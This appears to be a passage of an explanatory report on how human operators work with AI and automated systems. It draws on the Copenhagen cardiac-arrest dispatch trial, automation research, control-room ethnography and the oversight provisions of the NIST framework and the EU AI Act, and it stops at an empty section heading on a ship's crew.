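# Studying the people who operate AI systems: fieldwork, human factors and technical risk assessment

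## Operators, human factors and ethnography: the background

An operator is a person who uses, supervises or can overrule an automated or AI system as part of a job. Airline pilots, power station control room staff and radiologists who read scans with the help of software are all operators. Their work is AI-mediated when they see, judge or act through the output of an AI system. Two fields have studied operators for decades. Human factors is the applied science of fitting equipment, tasks and organisations to human abilities and limits. Ethnography is the study of people by observing them at length, and talking with them, where they live or work. Both fields study the person, whereas most standards and laws on AI risk concern the system and its accuracy, bias and robustness.

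### A dispatcher and an alert

In Copenhagen, medical calls to the emergency number 112 go to a dispatcher, usually a nurse and otherwise a paramedic. Fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest. When one does, the dispatcher has to work out what has happened from a bystander's words, then talk the bystander through chest compressions. After fifteen minutes without compressions, the patient is unlikely to survive.

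From September 2018 to the end of 2019, a machine-learning model ran alongside the dispatchers. It processed the call audio and calculated, second by second, the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The protocol then required the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. After that, the dispatcher decided what to do. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes the dispatcher as "in charge and responsible at all times".

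In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) compared the machine learning model with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests. The model flagged 85.0 per cent of the arrests, and the dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. The model also raised far more false alarms. When it signalled an arrest, it was right 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for the dispatchers.

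The same paper reports a randomised trial of whether the alerts helped dispatchers. The software showed the alert for about half of the flagged calls and suppressed it for the rest. Among the calls that turned out to be arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. These rates are not comparable with the 77.5 per cent because the trial counted only arrests that the model had flagged. AI-assisted dispatch has spread nonetheless, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from 2025, lists it among the tools in use around the world.

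In 22 of the trial's calls, the dispatcher did not recognise a cardiac arrest even though the alert was on the screen. Some dispatchers may have overlooked the alert and others may have read it and disbelieved it, but we can't tell which from the trial's figures. Blomberg and colleagues write of missing compliance and think, in hindsight, that they should have given the dispatchers more education. Amann and colleagues suggest lack of trust as a possible cause, and point to the false alarms and the absence of any explanation with an alert. Theirs is an informed guess, because their evidence came from four online workshops of researchers and practitioners, including the system's initiators, and not from observing dispatchers at work.

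Dispatchers would have had reason to distrust the alerts, since more than four in five were false. But obeying every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by only 2.7 per cent. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the model had found nothing, the trial had suppressed an alert, or the servers were down, as they were for about a quarter of calls.

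*Always already imperfect* (2023) reports fieldwork in an emergency medical unit that used AI to detect cardiac arrest. It describes how staff have to combine clinical, relational and technological expertise anew on each call. The AI matters to them in several ways that recognition rates don't measure. How it matters depends on the doubt and trust in each situation, and it matters even when it gives no response to a call.

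### The operator's side of the work

Lived-experience research uses people's own accounts of what a situation is like for them as evidence. In *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, a 2021 study that did not involve AI, interviewers asked dispatchers how they perceived their own role in citizens' access to emergency care, which can't be learned from call logs.

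Ethnographers observe people as well as talk to them. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed Apollo, a commercial AI system that supports staff during brain scans, at a Danish hospital from 2019 to 2024, and spent about 60 hours observing meetings, training and clinical work. That is a short time by the standards of classic anthropology, where researchers often live among the people they study for a year, and the three describe their fieldwork as "rapid".

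Such studies try to find out what an operator attends to, feels, doubts, intends and believes about the job while doing it. "Operator interiority" is a convenient description of this, not an established technical term. It includes attention, since operators can act only on alerts they have noticed, and doubt about what the machine shows. It also includes trust, which has more than one object. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) separates controllers' trust in one another, in the institution that trains them and holds them accountable, and in their tools. Interiority also covers boredom and a sense of responsibility, which may differ from the responsibility a protocol assigns.

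Professional identity, the sense of being a particular kind of worker with a particular skill, is perhaps the factor least visible to an engineer. *Look* (2025), which sets out psychological factors for research on AI at work, considers an AI that handles the settings of a complex machine in fabric production. The system might take away the specialists' feeling of competence and change their professional identity. They might feel less in control because they have handed over critical tasks, or more in control because a competent system reassures them. These are possibilities for research, not findings, but they do show that nobody can infer an operator's state of mind from the machine's design.

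### Human factors and the ironies of automation

Human factors took shape during the Second World War, when psychologists working with the air forces studied why trained pilots pulled the wrong lever and why radar operators missed signals. Early researchers often listed what people do better and what machines do better, and divided the work accordingly. Engineers still call such a comparison a Fitts list, after the American psychologist Paul Fitts. As automation spread through aircraft and process plants, researchers began to study the tasks it left to people. Many still start from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants with examples from the flight deck.

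The argument begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Broadly, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it isn't.

Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, and they lose that skill if they don't use it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching an automatic system, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. Deskilling is this loss of an ability through lack of use after a machine takes over the task. Operators' knowledge of the process also decays, because people build such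 knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, and recall it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm hasn't had that time. And if the plant needs a manual takeover, something has probably gone wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though automation has reduced their skill.

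Monitoring the plant is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The more basic problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Operators can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring job "an impossible task".

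The paper also describes the operator's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, both for their status and for their confidence that they could cope.

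The final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, train on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and an anecdote or two, without running an experiment. Later research supports the core of the argument. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, restates the ironies for people who work with AI and adds newer findings. One is the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while it works properly, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Another is that the more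 reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take control.

The argument only partly fits the Copenhagen dispatchers, who still handled every call themselves and so lost no practice when the model was introduced. A study that Bainbridge mentions in passing is closer to their situation. In that study, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

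### Suchman and the photocopier

Anthropologists approached the same problem differently. Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology at Berkeley, did her dissertation research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which helped develop the personal computer. The dissertation became a Xerox report in 1985 and a book in 1987. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science.

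In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied a large photocopier with an "expert help system" to guide people through its use. The user answered questions on a screen about the originals and the copies wanted. The system derived a job specification from the answers and a plan from the specification, then presented the plan as instructions, one step at a time. It detected the user's selections on the screen and certain changes in the machine, such as the opening of a cover, and matched each to a place in the plan to select the next instruction. The design was based on the assumption that a person who is following the instructions is following the plan.

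Suchman studied people's first encounters with the machine using conversation analysis, which closely examines how people in a conversation make themselves understood turn by turn. The assumption did not hold, because the plan determined what the system did but the users had no such plan in their heads. They had a series of instructions and had to work out what each one meant with the machine in front of them, since an instruction never mentions everything a person must do to carry it out.

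Suchman's report opens by comparing two navigators, a comparison that goes back to the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and responds to wind, waves, current and stars along the way. He can point to the objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. Suchman also argues that a plan is like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in view.

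Suchman did not deny that people make plans. Replying to Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who defended a symbolic account of situated action, she held that plans are products of action and resources for it, but do not control it. This complicates the study of work, because a procedure written in advance is vague about circumstances nobody can foresee, and people looking back tend to recount the action as though it had gone according to plan. Her evidence comes from new users of one photocopier, so it cannot show how often help systems fail, but it does show that engineers can build a false picture of the user into a design.

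### Two ways of describing a job

Anderson recounts in a paper on ethnography and system design that Suchman wanted designers to supplement their usual "user modelling" with detailed observation of ordinary people's work. Human-factors researchers usually start from a defined task and measure how long people take, how many errors they make or how heavy their workload is, whereas ethnographers start by asking how the people doing the work understand the task.

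An emergency call taker's central role is to send help, but *Doing "Care Work" in Emergency Service Calls*, a close analysis of 24 calls, finds that call takers also look after callers' physical and emotional safety until the police arrive. Hedman (2016), in *Managing Medical Emergency Calls*, an ethnography of a Swedish control centre, likewise treats managing emotion as part of the work. Half a minute spent steadying a frightened caller may count as delay if the task is to recognise an emergency fast, but it is part of the job if the task is to help the caller. It would take a quantitative study, rather than an analysis of 24 calls, to show how often this happens and what its drawbacks are.

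Human factors and ethnography are not sharply separated, as Bainbridge's remarks on boredom and status show, but they tend to treat operators' feelings differently. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers to keep the user at an optimum state of arousal and to avoid so much automation that the user gets bored. It treats boredom as a quantity to adjust, while an ethnographer would also want to know how operators fill the dull hours and what those hours mean to them.

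The field has terms for some of the ways operators go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a dispatcher might stop asking about the patient's breathing because no alert has appeared. Complacency is slack monitoring of a system that has worked well for a long time, as when a plant operator copies readings into the log and misses that one of them is drifting. Bainbridge described complacency without using the word. The figures from the Copenhagen trial point to the opposite problem, dispatchers not acting on correct alerts. A researcher who looked only for over-reliance would have missed this, the trial's main result.

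Work as imagined is the job as procedures and designers describe it, and work as done is the job as people carry it out. Copenhagen's protocol had dispatchers question the caller again after an alert, but Amann and colleagues report that they rarely acted on alerts adequately. Such a gap may have causes other than disobedience. Suchman retells a study of medical interviews in which doctors had complained that patients hid important symptoms until the end of the visit. The researchers, Beckman and Frankel, found that the doctors' own opening questions had cut the patients short. The patients did not know the plan of the interview, so they were not departing from it. Copenhagen's dispatchers did know their protocol, so the parallel is loose, but the trial's figures do not show what else they were dealing with when an alert came up.

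## What assessments of accuracy, bias and robustness measure

The share of arrests that the Copenhagen model flagged is a typical measure in an assessment of an AI system. Two texts have done much to define what else an assessment should include. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, policing or medical devices.

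### Accuracy

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, uses an international standard's definition of accuracy, the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Accepted values matter because assessors rarely know the true ones. They rely instead on a reference standard, the best available record of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of several specialists. If the specialists share a mistake, a system that reproduces it will count as accurate. In an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, NIST warns that this "ground truth" may not exist.

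The assessor compares the system's output with a reference standard case by case, counts the correct results and the errors, and calculates the usual measures from those counts. The published figures for the Copenhagen model imply that, in 169,049 calls, it flagged about 944 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, missed about 166 and raised some 4,360 false alarms.

| Measure | Calculation | Copenhagen model |
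|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | flagged arrests ÷ all arrests | 85.0% |
| Miss rate | missed arrests ÷ all arrests | 15.0% |
| False-alarm rate | other calls flagged ÷ all other calls | 2.6% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged arrests ÷ all flagged calls | 17.8% |
| Share correct | correct results ÷ all calls | 97.3% |

The last row is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by accuracy, but it is the least useful. Because so few calls are arrests, a model that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.3 per cent of calls but would miss every arrest. Operators directly experience the positive predictive value, which is the chance that an alert is correct. It depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. If one call in ten were an arrest, about 78 per cent of the same model's alerts would be correct, with no change in its sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

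Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Operators never see this number and work only with the alarms produced at one threshold.

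Neither the AI Act nor the NIST text sets a pass mark. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must state in the instructions what that level is and which measures they used. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, but asks for realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. It also says assessors may break results down by segments of the data.

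### Bias

Assessors usually measure bias by calculating the miss rate or the false-alarm rate separately for groups such as men and women and reporting the difference. But these measures can give conflicting results.

A system can have the same error rates in two groups even though its alarms are much weaker evidence in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with 200 true cases in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, the system misses 10 per cent of the true cases and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of the other people. In the first group it produces 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alarms are correct. In the second it produces 90 of each, so only half are correct. Changing the threshold for one group can make these two percentages equal, but only by making the error rates unequal. Where a condition is more common in one group than the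 other, no system that makes both kinds of error can have the same miss rate, false alarm rate and percentage of correct alarms in both groups, so somebody has to decide which difference counts as unfair.

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses bias mainly through requirements on data. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect and reduce them. The data must also represent the people on whom the system will be used. To check for differences between ethnic groups, a provider needs to know each person's ethnicity, but data protection law restricts the use of this information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 extend the legal basis for some of this processing.

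NIST's idea of bias is broader. Besides computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples, it includes systemic bias in organisations and society, and human-cognitive bias, which concerns how people, including operators, use an AI system's information to make a decision or fill in missing information. An assessor can calculate a gap in miss rates from a stored test set, but an operator's cognitive bias appears only when the operator uses the system.

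### Robustness

NIST adopts a definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". An assessor tests this by changing the conditions and recording how far performance falls on the same measure. If a system finds 90 per cent of tumours at the hospital where its developers trained it and 80 per cent at a hospital with older scanners, its sensitivity has fallen by ten percentage points. Assessors may also blur the images, test on data from a later year or deliberately alter inputs to fool the system. NIST adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, which is harder to express as a percentage.

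Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. It mentions backups, fail-safe plans, and protection against attackers who tamper with training data or craft deceptive inputs. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Operators can contribute to such a loop, because a system learns from its own output if staff approve most of its suggestions without much thought and it is then trained on the approved cases.

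What counts as a change of conditions depends on what the assessor includes in the system. A test on recorded emergency calls could show how well the Copenhagen model worked despite background noise, but it would not detect the server failures that sometimes left dispatchers without the model.

### The same AI with different operators

A small calculation shows how much can depend on the operator while all these measures stay the same. Suppose an AI that reads scans misses 10 per cent of true cases, and a person reading alone misses 20 per cent. When they work together, the person acts on every alarm. When the AI gives the all-clear, the person accepts it without looking in a share *d* of cases and reads the scan properly in the rest. The pair misses a true case only if the AI misses it and the person then either doesn't look or looks and misses it too. If their errors are independent:

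joint miss rate = 0.10 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.20)

The AI misses 100 of 1,000 true cases. A person who checks every all-clear finds 80 of the missed cases, leaving 20, a joint miss rate of 2 per cent. If the person checks only half of the all-clears, 60 cases remain missed (6 per cent), and if they check none, all 100 do (10 per cent). The AI's sensitivity is 90 per cent in all three situations, so testing the AI alone would not distinguish between them.

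Even the last of these improves on the person working alone, who would have missed 200. But a specialist who misses only 5 per cent alone would do worse with this AI than without it if they accepted more than about 47 per cent of its all-clears unchecked.

The share *d* also affects bias and robustness. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of cases in each of two groups, but the operator accepts without checking 20 per cent of all-clears for one group and 80 per cent for the other. The joint miss rates are then 3.6 and 8.4 per cent. A bias test of the AI alone would not detect this gap. Or suppose that a new scanner doubles the AI's miss rate to 20 per cent. The joint rate then rises from 2 to 4 per cent if the operator checks every all-clear, and from 10 to 20 per cent if the operator checks none.

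Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A faint tumour is hard for both software and people to detect, so the person will probably miss more than 20 per cent of the cases that the AI has missed. The formula should therefore replace 0.20 with *q*, the person's miss rate on those cases. The person's overall miss rate can still be 20 per cent for every value of *q* below.

| Share of all-clears accepted unchecked (*d*) | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.20 (independent) | *q* = 0.60 | *q* = 1 |
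|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last column, where errors are perfectly correlated, checking achieves nothing because the person misses everything the AI misses. How much an operator's diligence helps therefore depends on whether the operator can catch what the AI misses, and the AI's overall miss rate does not measure this.

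The formula also makes the generous assumption that people act on every correct alarm. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers failed to recognise about 7 per cent of the arrests for which the software showed an alert. If the person in the example failed to act on 7 per cent of correct alarms, the joint miss rate would rise by about six percentage points, whatever the value of *d*. The formula assumes too that operators skip checks at random, although an experienced reader may skip the easy scans and look closely at the unusual ones. Finally, it counts only misses, but checking every all-clear takes longer and adds some false alarms, so it may be reasonable to accept some all-clears unchecked to save time.

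There is also no reason for *d* to stay the same. Suppose that one scan in a hundred shows a true case and that the AI raises a false alarm on a tenth of the others. Among 100,000 scans, it will give about 89,200 all-clears, of which 100 will be wrong. A conscientious operator has to read nearly 900 cleared scans to find each case the AI has missed, which is close to the kind of watch that Mackworth's subjects could not keep up. A better AI makes the errors even rarer. If an improved version missed only 5 per cent of cases, but operators who used to check every cleared scan now checked half, the joint miss rate would rise from 2 to 3 per cent. This would be a small example of the lumberjack effect, but only a study of real operators can show whether *d* rises like this in practice.

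### Operators in the NIST framework and the AI Act

The summary in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists "who operates it" among the possible sources of an AI system's risks. NIST describes all its trustworthiness characteristics as socio-technical, meaning that each depends on people and organisations as well as software. It also states that measures of accuracy should consider human-AI teaming. The joint miss rate would be one such measure.

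In the framework's appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST also calls for clear definitions of who decides and who oversees, and notes that people interpret the same output differently. It warns that in some tasks an AI can amplify human biases until the joint decisions are more biased than those of the person or the AI alone, but says that well-organised teams can do better than either. It adds, as an ethnographer might, that turning complex human behaviour into quantities can remove context that a risk assessor needs.

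The appendix ends by suggesting that it may be useful to collect data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in use. The reasons would have helped to explain the missed arrests in the Copenhagen trial. But *d* would not appear in the data, because an operator who checks an all-clear and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never looked.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, lists "human-AI configuration" as one of twelve risks. The heading covers automation bias and over-reliance, emotional entanglement with a system, and aversion to algorithms, so it includes trusting a machine too little. A footnote offers one possible grouping of the twelve risks and puts this one under misuse by humans, which is odd, because a radiologist who gradually stops double-checking a reliable program is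 not misusing it as a fraudster would. The cause may lie in the program's reliability or the number of scans the radiologist has to read. The profile's suggested actions deal mainly with governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, because its working group focused on those.

The AI Act goes further in one respect, since it makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

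In the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "operator" means a provider, manufacturer, deployer, importer or similar party, in practice usually a company, rather than the people who operate the system. The Act also exempts AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

Article 15 requires a provider to declare a system's level of accuracy and the measure used. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the overseer to be aware of the tendency towards automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how strong that tendency is. Awareness may not change much, since an operator who knows about automation bias can still have 900 scans to read.

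Other parts of the Act leave more room to consider the operator. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. If that purpose is to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests, the randomised trial was a better measure of performance than the model's sensitivity. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes use that departs from the intended purpose as a result of foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions tell staff to check every result, a regulator could argue that skipping checks is misuse of this kind.

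### The human-factors criticism

In April 2022 NIST received comments on the first draft of its AI framework from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who had chaired the National Academies panel on human-AI teaming. In *Comments on AI Framework*, Endsley (2022) praised the draft for addressing how AI affects human performance and decisions. But Endsley also wrote, in response to the figure that set out the draft's characteristics, that the socio-technical aspects of human-AI interaction "go far beyond" explainability and bias.

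Endsley's comment explains that automation can leave people less vigilant and less actively engaged, so that they no longer understand what the system is doing. Operators need a display that shows, in real time, how the AI interprets the situation, how confident it is and what it will do next. They also need the means and the training to intervene, since an overseer who notices an error but can't correct it has no meaningful control. Endsley wanted NIST to list the loss of skills among the possible harms and to treat resilience as a joint effect of the AI and the person. The comment also recommended Human Readiness Levels, a published scale that rates how ready a system is for its intended users and calls for tests with such users throughout development.

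The final framework, published nine months later, included the appendix on human-AI interaction, but the appendix does not mention vigilance, situation awareness or the loss of skill. None of the framework's seven main characteristics concerns how well a person and a system work together. NIST could fairly answer that it wants assessors to consider people under every heading, but an assessor can consider human-AI teaming in a paragraph of the accuracy report without watching anyone use the system. Endsley's letter contains no new data and relies on the research that the National Academies panel had reviewed.

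NIST itself acknowledged a gap by making guidance on human factors and human-AI teaming a top priority in its roadmap for the framework. The National Academies then organised a workshop on human and organisational factors in AI risk management, held in several sessions in the summer of 2024. The National Academies' *Statement of Task* (2025) describes the workshop's aim as finding approaches for a more detailed guidance document to complement the framework.

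The National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025) records proposals from individual speakers at the July session and contains no agreed recommendations. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued that meaningful human control first requires more research on the different people and decision-making loops involved in an AI system. Elish also thought organisations should work with the intended users to define the problem before deploying a tool. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted to prohibit systems that nobody can control after deployment. Ravi Parikh, of the planning committee, was less worried about autonomy and argued that autonomous systems can bring large benefits if experts inform their design and fit them to their purpose.

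Elham Tabassi, answering for NIST, said that the framework allows for quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods, and that observations researchers now analyse qualitatively could develop into measures. NIST's ARIA programme already provides for field testing alongside tests of the model. So NIST does not object in principle to evidence from observing operators, but the framework only permits such evidence, and a busy organisation can leave it out.

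### The rules in late 2026

NIST is revising the framework after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those instructions do not concern operators. NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives no date for a new version, and the roadmap still describes the guidance on human factors as something NIST intends to investigate. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though legal definitions stay the same for now.

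Most of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 10, 14 and 15. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review's examples of stand-alone systems are those used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

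One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements a company can test. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that, as of October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

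NIST has started on a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes power stations and their control rooms. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline it in *Concept Note*, a two-page document dated 7 April. They stress deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and robustness against attack. They use "operators" to mean the organisations that run the infrastructure. People who supervise AI appear in two of the eight example systems. One is a compliance monitor that keeps a human in the loop, and the other alerts human supervisors "to take additional measures" when its performance drops.

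The note is a request for comments, and the finished profile may cover staffing, training and workload in more detail. In the note, Sheh and Stanley do not discuss what those supervisors would need to know when the alert came or how they would have stayed in practice, both problems that Bainbridge raised in 1983.

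## Control rooms: what observers found before machine learning

Around 1990, well before control rooms used machine learning, researchers began observing them for long periods. Much of the equipment was simple, and some of it was paper. Engineers were planning to replace it, and the researchers wanted to know what operators did with it that the manuals didn't describe.

### Paper strips in air traffic control

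En route controllers guide aircraft between airports. In the 1990s they worked mainly from radar, which showed where each aircraft was, and from flight progress strips. A strip is a slip of paper that gives one aircraft's flight number, route, height and expected times. Controllers kept the strips in racks beside the radar and wrote on them each instruction they gave to a pilot.

At Lancaster University, the sociologists John Hughes, Dave Randall and Dan Shapiro worked with software engineers who wanted to put British controllers' strips on a screen. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues give the engineers' side of the project in *Cooperative Systems Design* (1994). The engineers had assumed that the computer should sort the strips, because designers usually automate repetitive work. The fieldwork changed their minds. A controller who puts a new strip in its place has to read it and look at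 the strips around it, which keeps the controller's mental picture of the traffic up to date. If the computer inserted the strip, the controller would first have to notice the change, and small changes on a screen are easy to miss.

The assistants caught errors while doing work that looked just as easy to automate. They read each strip as they fitted it into a holder whose colour showed the aircraft's heading, and they noticed mistakes such as a familiar flight number with the wrong destination.

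In *Is Paper Safer?* (1999), Mackay describes four months with one team of controllers near Paris, including nights and weekends. She took notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed almost half of it. The controllers repeatedly checked every aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the paper flight strips, even when there was only one. Several distrusted tools that would spare them this routine in busy periods, because they feared that quiet periods would become more boring and that they would stop paying attention. On taking over a position, most controllers touched every strip and moved a few. Mackay concluded that rearranging the strips mattered more than their final layout.

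Handling the strips also kept colleagues informed. A planning controller, who receives incoming flights, sits beside the radar controller, who talks to the pilots. If a new flight could wait, the planner kept its strip out of the radar controller's sight. If the flight needed attention soon, the planner slid the strip to the edge of the radar controller's view, and if it was urgent, put the strip right in front of them. The radar controller could still finish a thought before looking. The Copenhagen dispatchers' alert, by contrast, appeared on the main screen regardless of what the dispatcher was doing.

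Mackay also visited Maastricht, where the host, who was not a controller, said that controllers had replaced paper strips with electronic ones. In two days Mackay saw only one person use the electronic strips, a student taking a qualifying test. The controllers explained that the electronic strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless". They wrote notes by hand on the backs of old paper strips instead. At the Amsterdam approach centre, another host said that controllers no longer wrote on strips and handed over about 50 used ones, four-fifths of which had writing on them.

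Maastricht's traffic was much simpler than Paris's, and an aircraft spent only two to five minutes in a sector. Its controllers may have ignored the electronic strips partly because they could manage without strips of any kind.

### An experiment without strips

Fieldwork of this kind shows how controllers used the strips, but not whether they would do worse without them. An American experiment suggests that they might not. In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996), 20 controllers from the Atlanta centre each handled two simulated 25-minute sessions, one with strips and one with only a notepad. Neither an expert's assessment of their performance nor the workload they reported differed significantly between the sessions.

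Without strips, the controllers called up flight plans on the computer nearly four times as often. They watched the radar for 19 minutes instead of 14, although several believed they had watched it less. They took an average of 35 seconds to grant pilots' requests, instead of 24. Eleven of the 20 preferred the session without strips.

This result challenges the ethnographers' account, but the experiment left out much of what they had described. Each controller worked alone, so the experiment could not detect any effect on colleagues' awareness. Twenty-five busy minutes are also too short to test what happens to attention during a quiet night. Automatic sorting went untested because there was nothing to sort. The experiment does count against any claim that controllers must handle paper to keep a picture of the traffic. Controllers generally think that the writing helps. *When and Why Do Controllers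 Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, by Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, draws on about 220 hours of observation at five American centres and reports that controllers valued their marks as an aid to memory and communication.

### Monitoring a nuclear power plant

Bainbridge's account of monitoring relied on laboratory experiments in which very little happened. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, found that a control room in normal operation is much busier. According to another report on the fieldwork, *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, the team observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours. In a talk about the study, Roth described two Canadian plants, one with an older control room of hard-wired analogue instruments and one with a newer control room.

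The operators' main difficulty was that too much was happening. In a large plant some equipment is always out of service for maintenance or testing, so alarms are lit and readings look odd when nothing is wrong. To decide which of these signs to pursue, operators had to know what was going on in the plant that day. Mumaw and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as active problem-solving, which is hard in a different way from watching a dial that never moves.

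Operators also adapted the control room to make monitoring easier. An operator might leave a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to watch that reading, or move an adjustable alarm limit close to the present value so that the alarm would sound at a small change. Designers had intended the alarm to warn of trouble, but the operator was using it as a reminder to check the reading. Operators also found ways to reduce meaningless changes on the panels so that the important ones stood out.

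Redesigning the room can interfere with these tricks. A touch screen has no door to leave open, and software that filters out unimportant alarms could suppress one that an operator had set as a reminder. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, later studied a computer-based control room, where operators pursued much the same strategies by different means. An open door might mean nothing to the next shift, but nobody counted how often that happened, so the fieldwork does not provide a failure rate.

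### A ship's crew and its instruments

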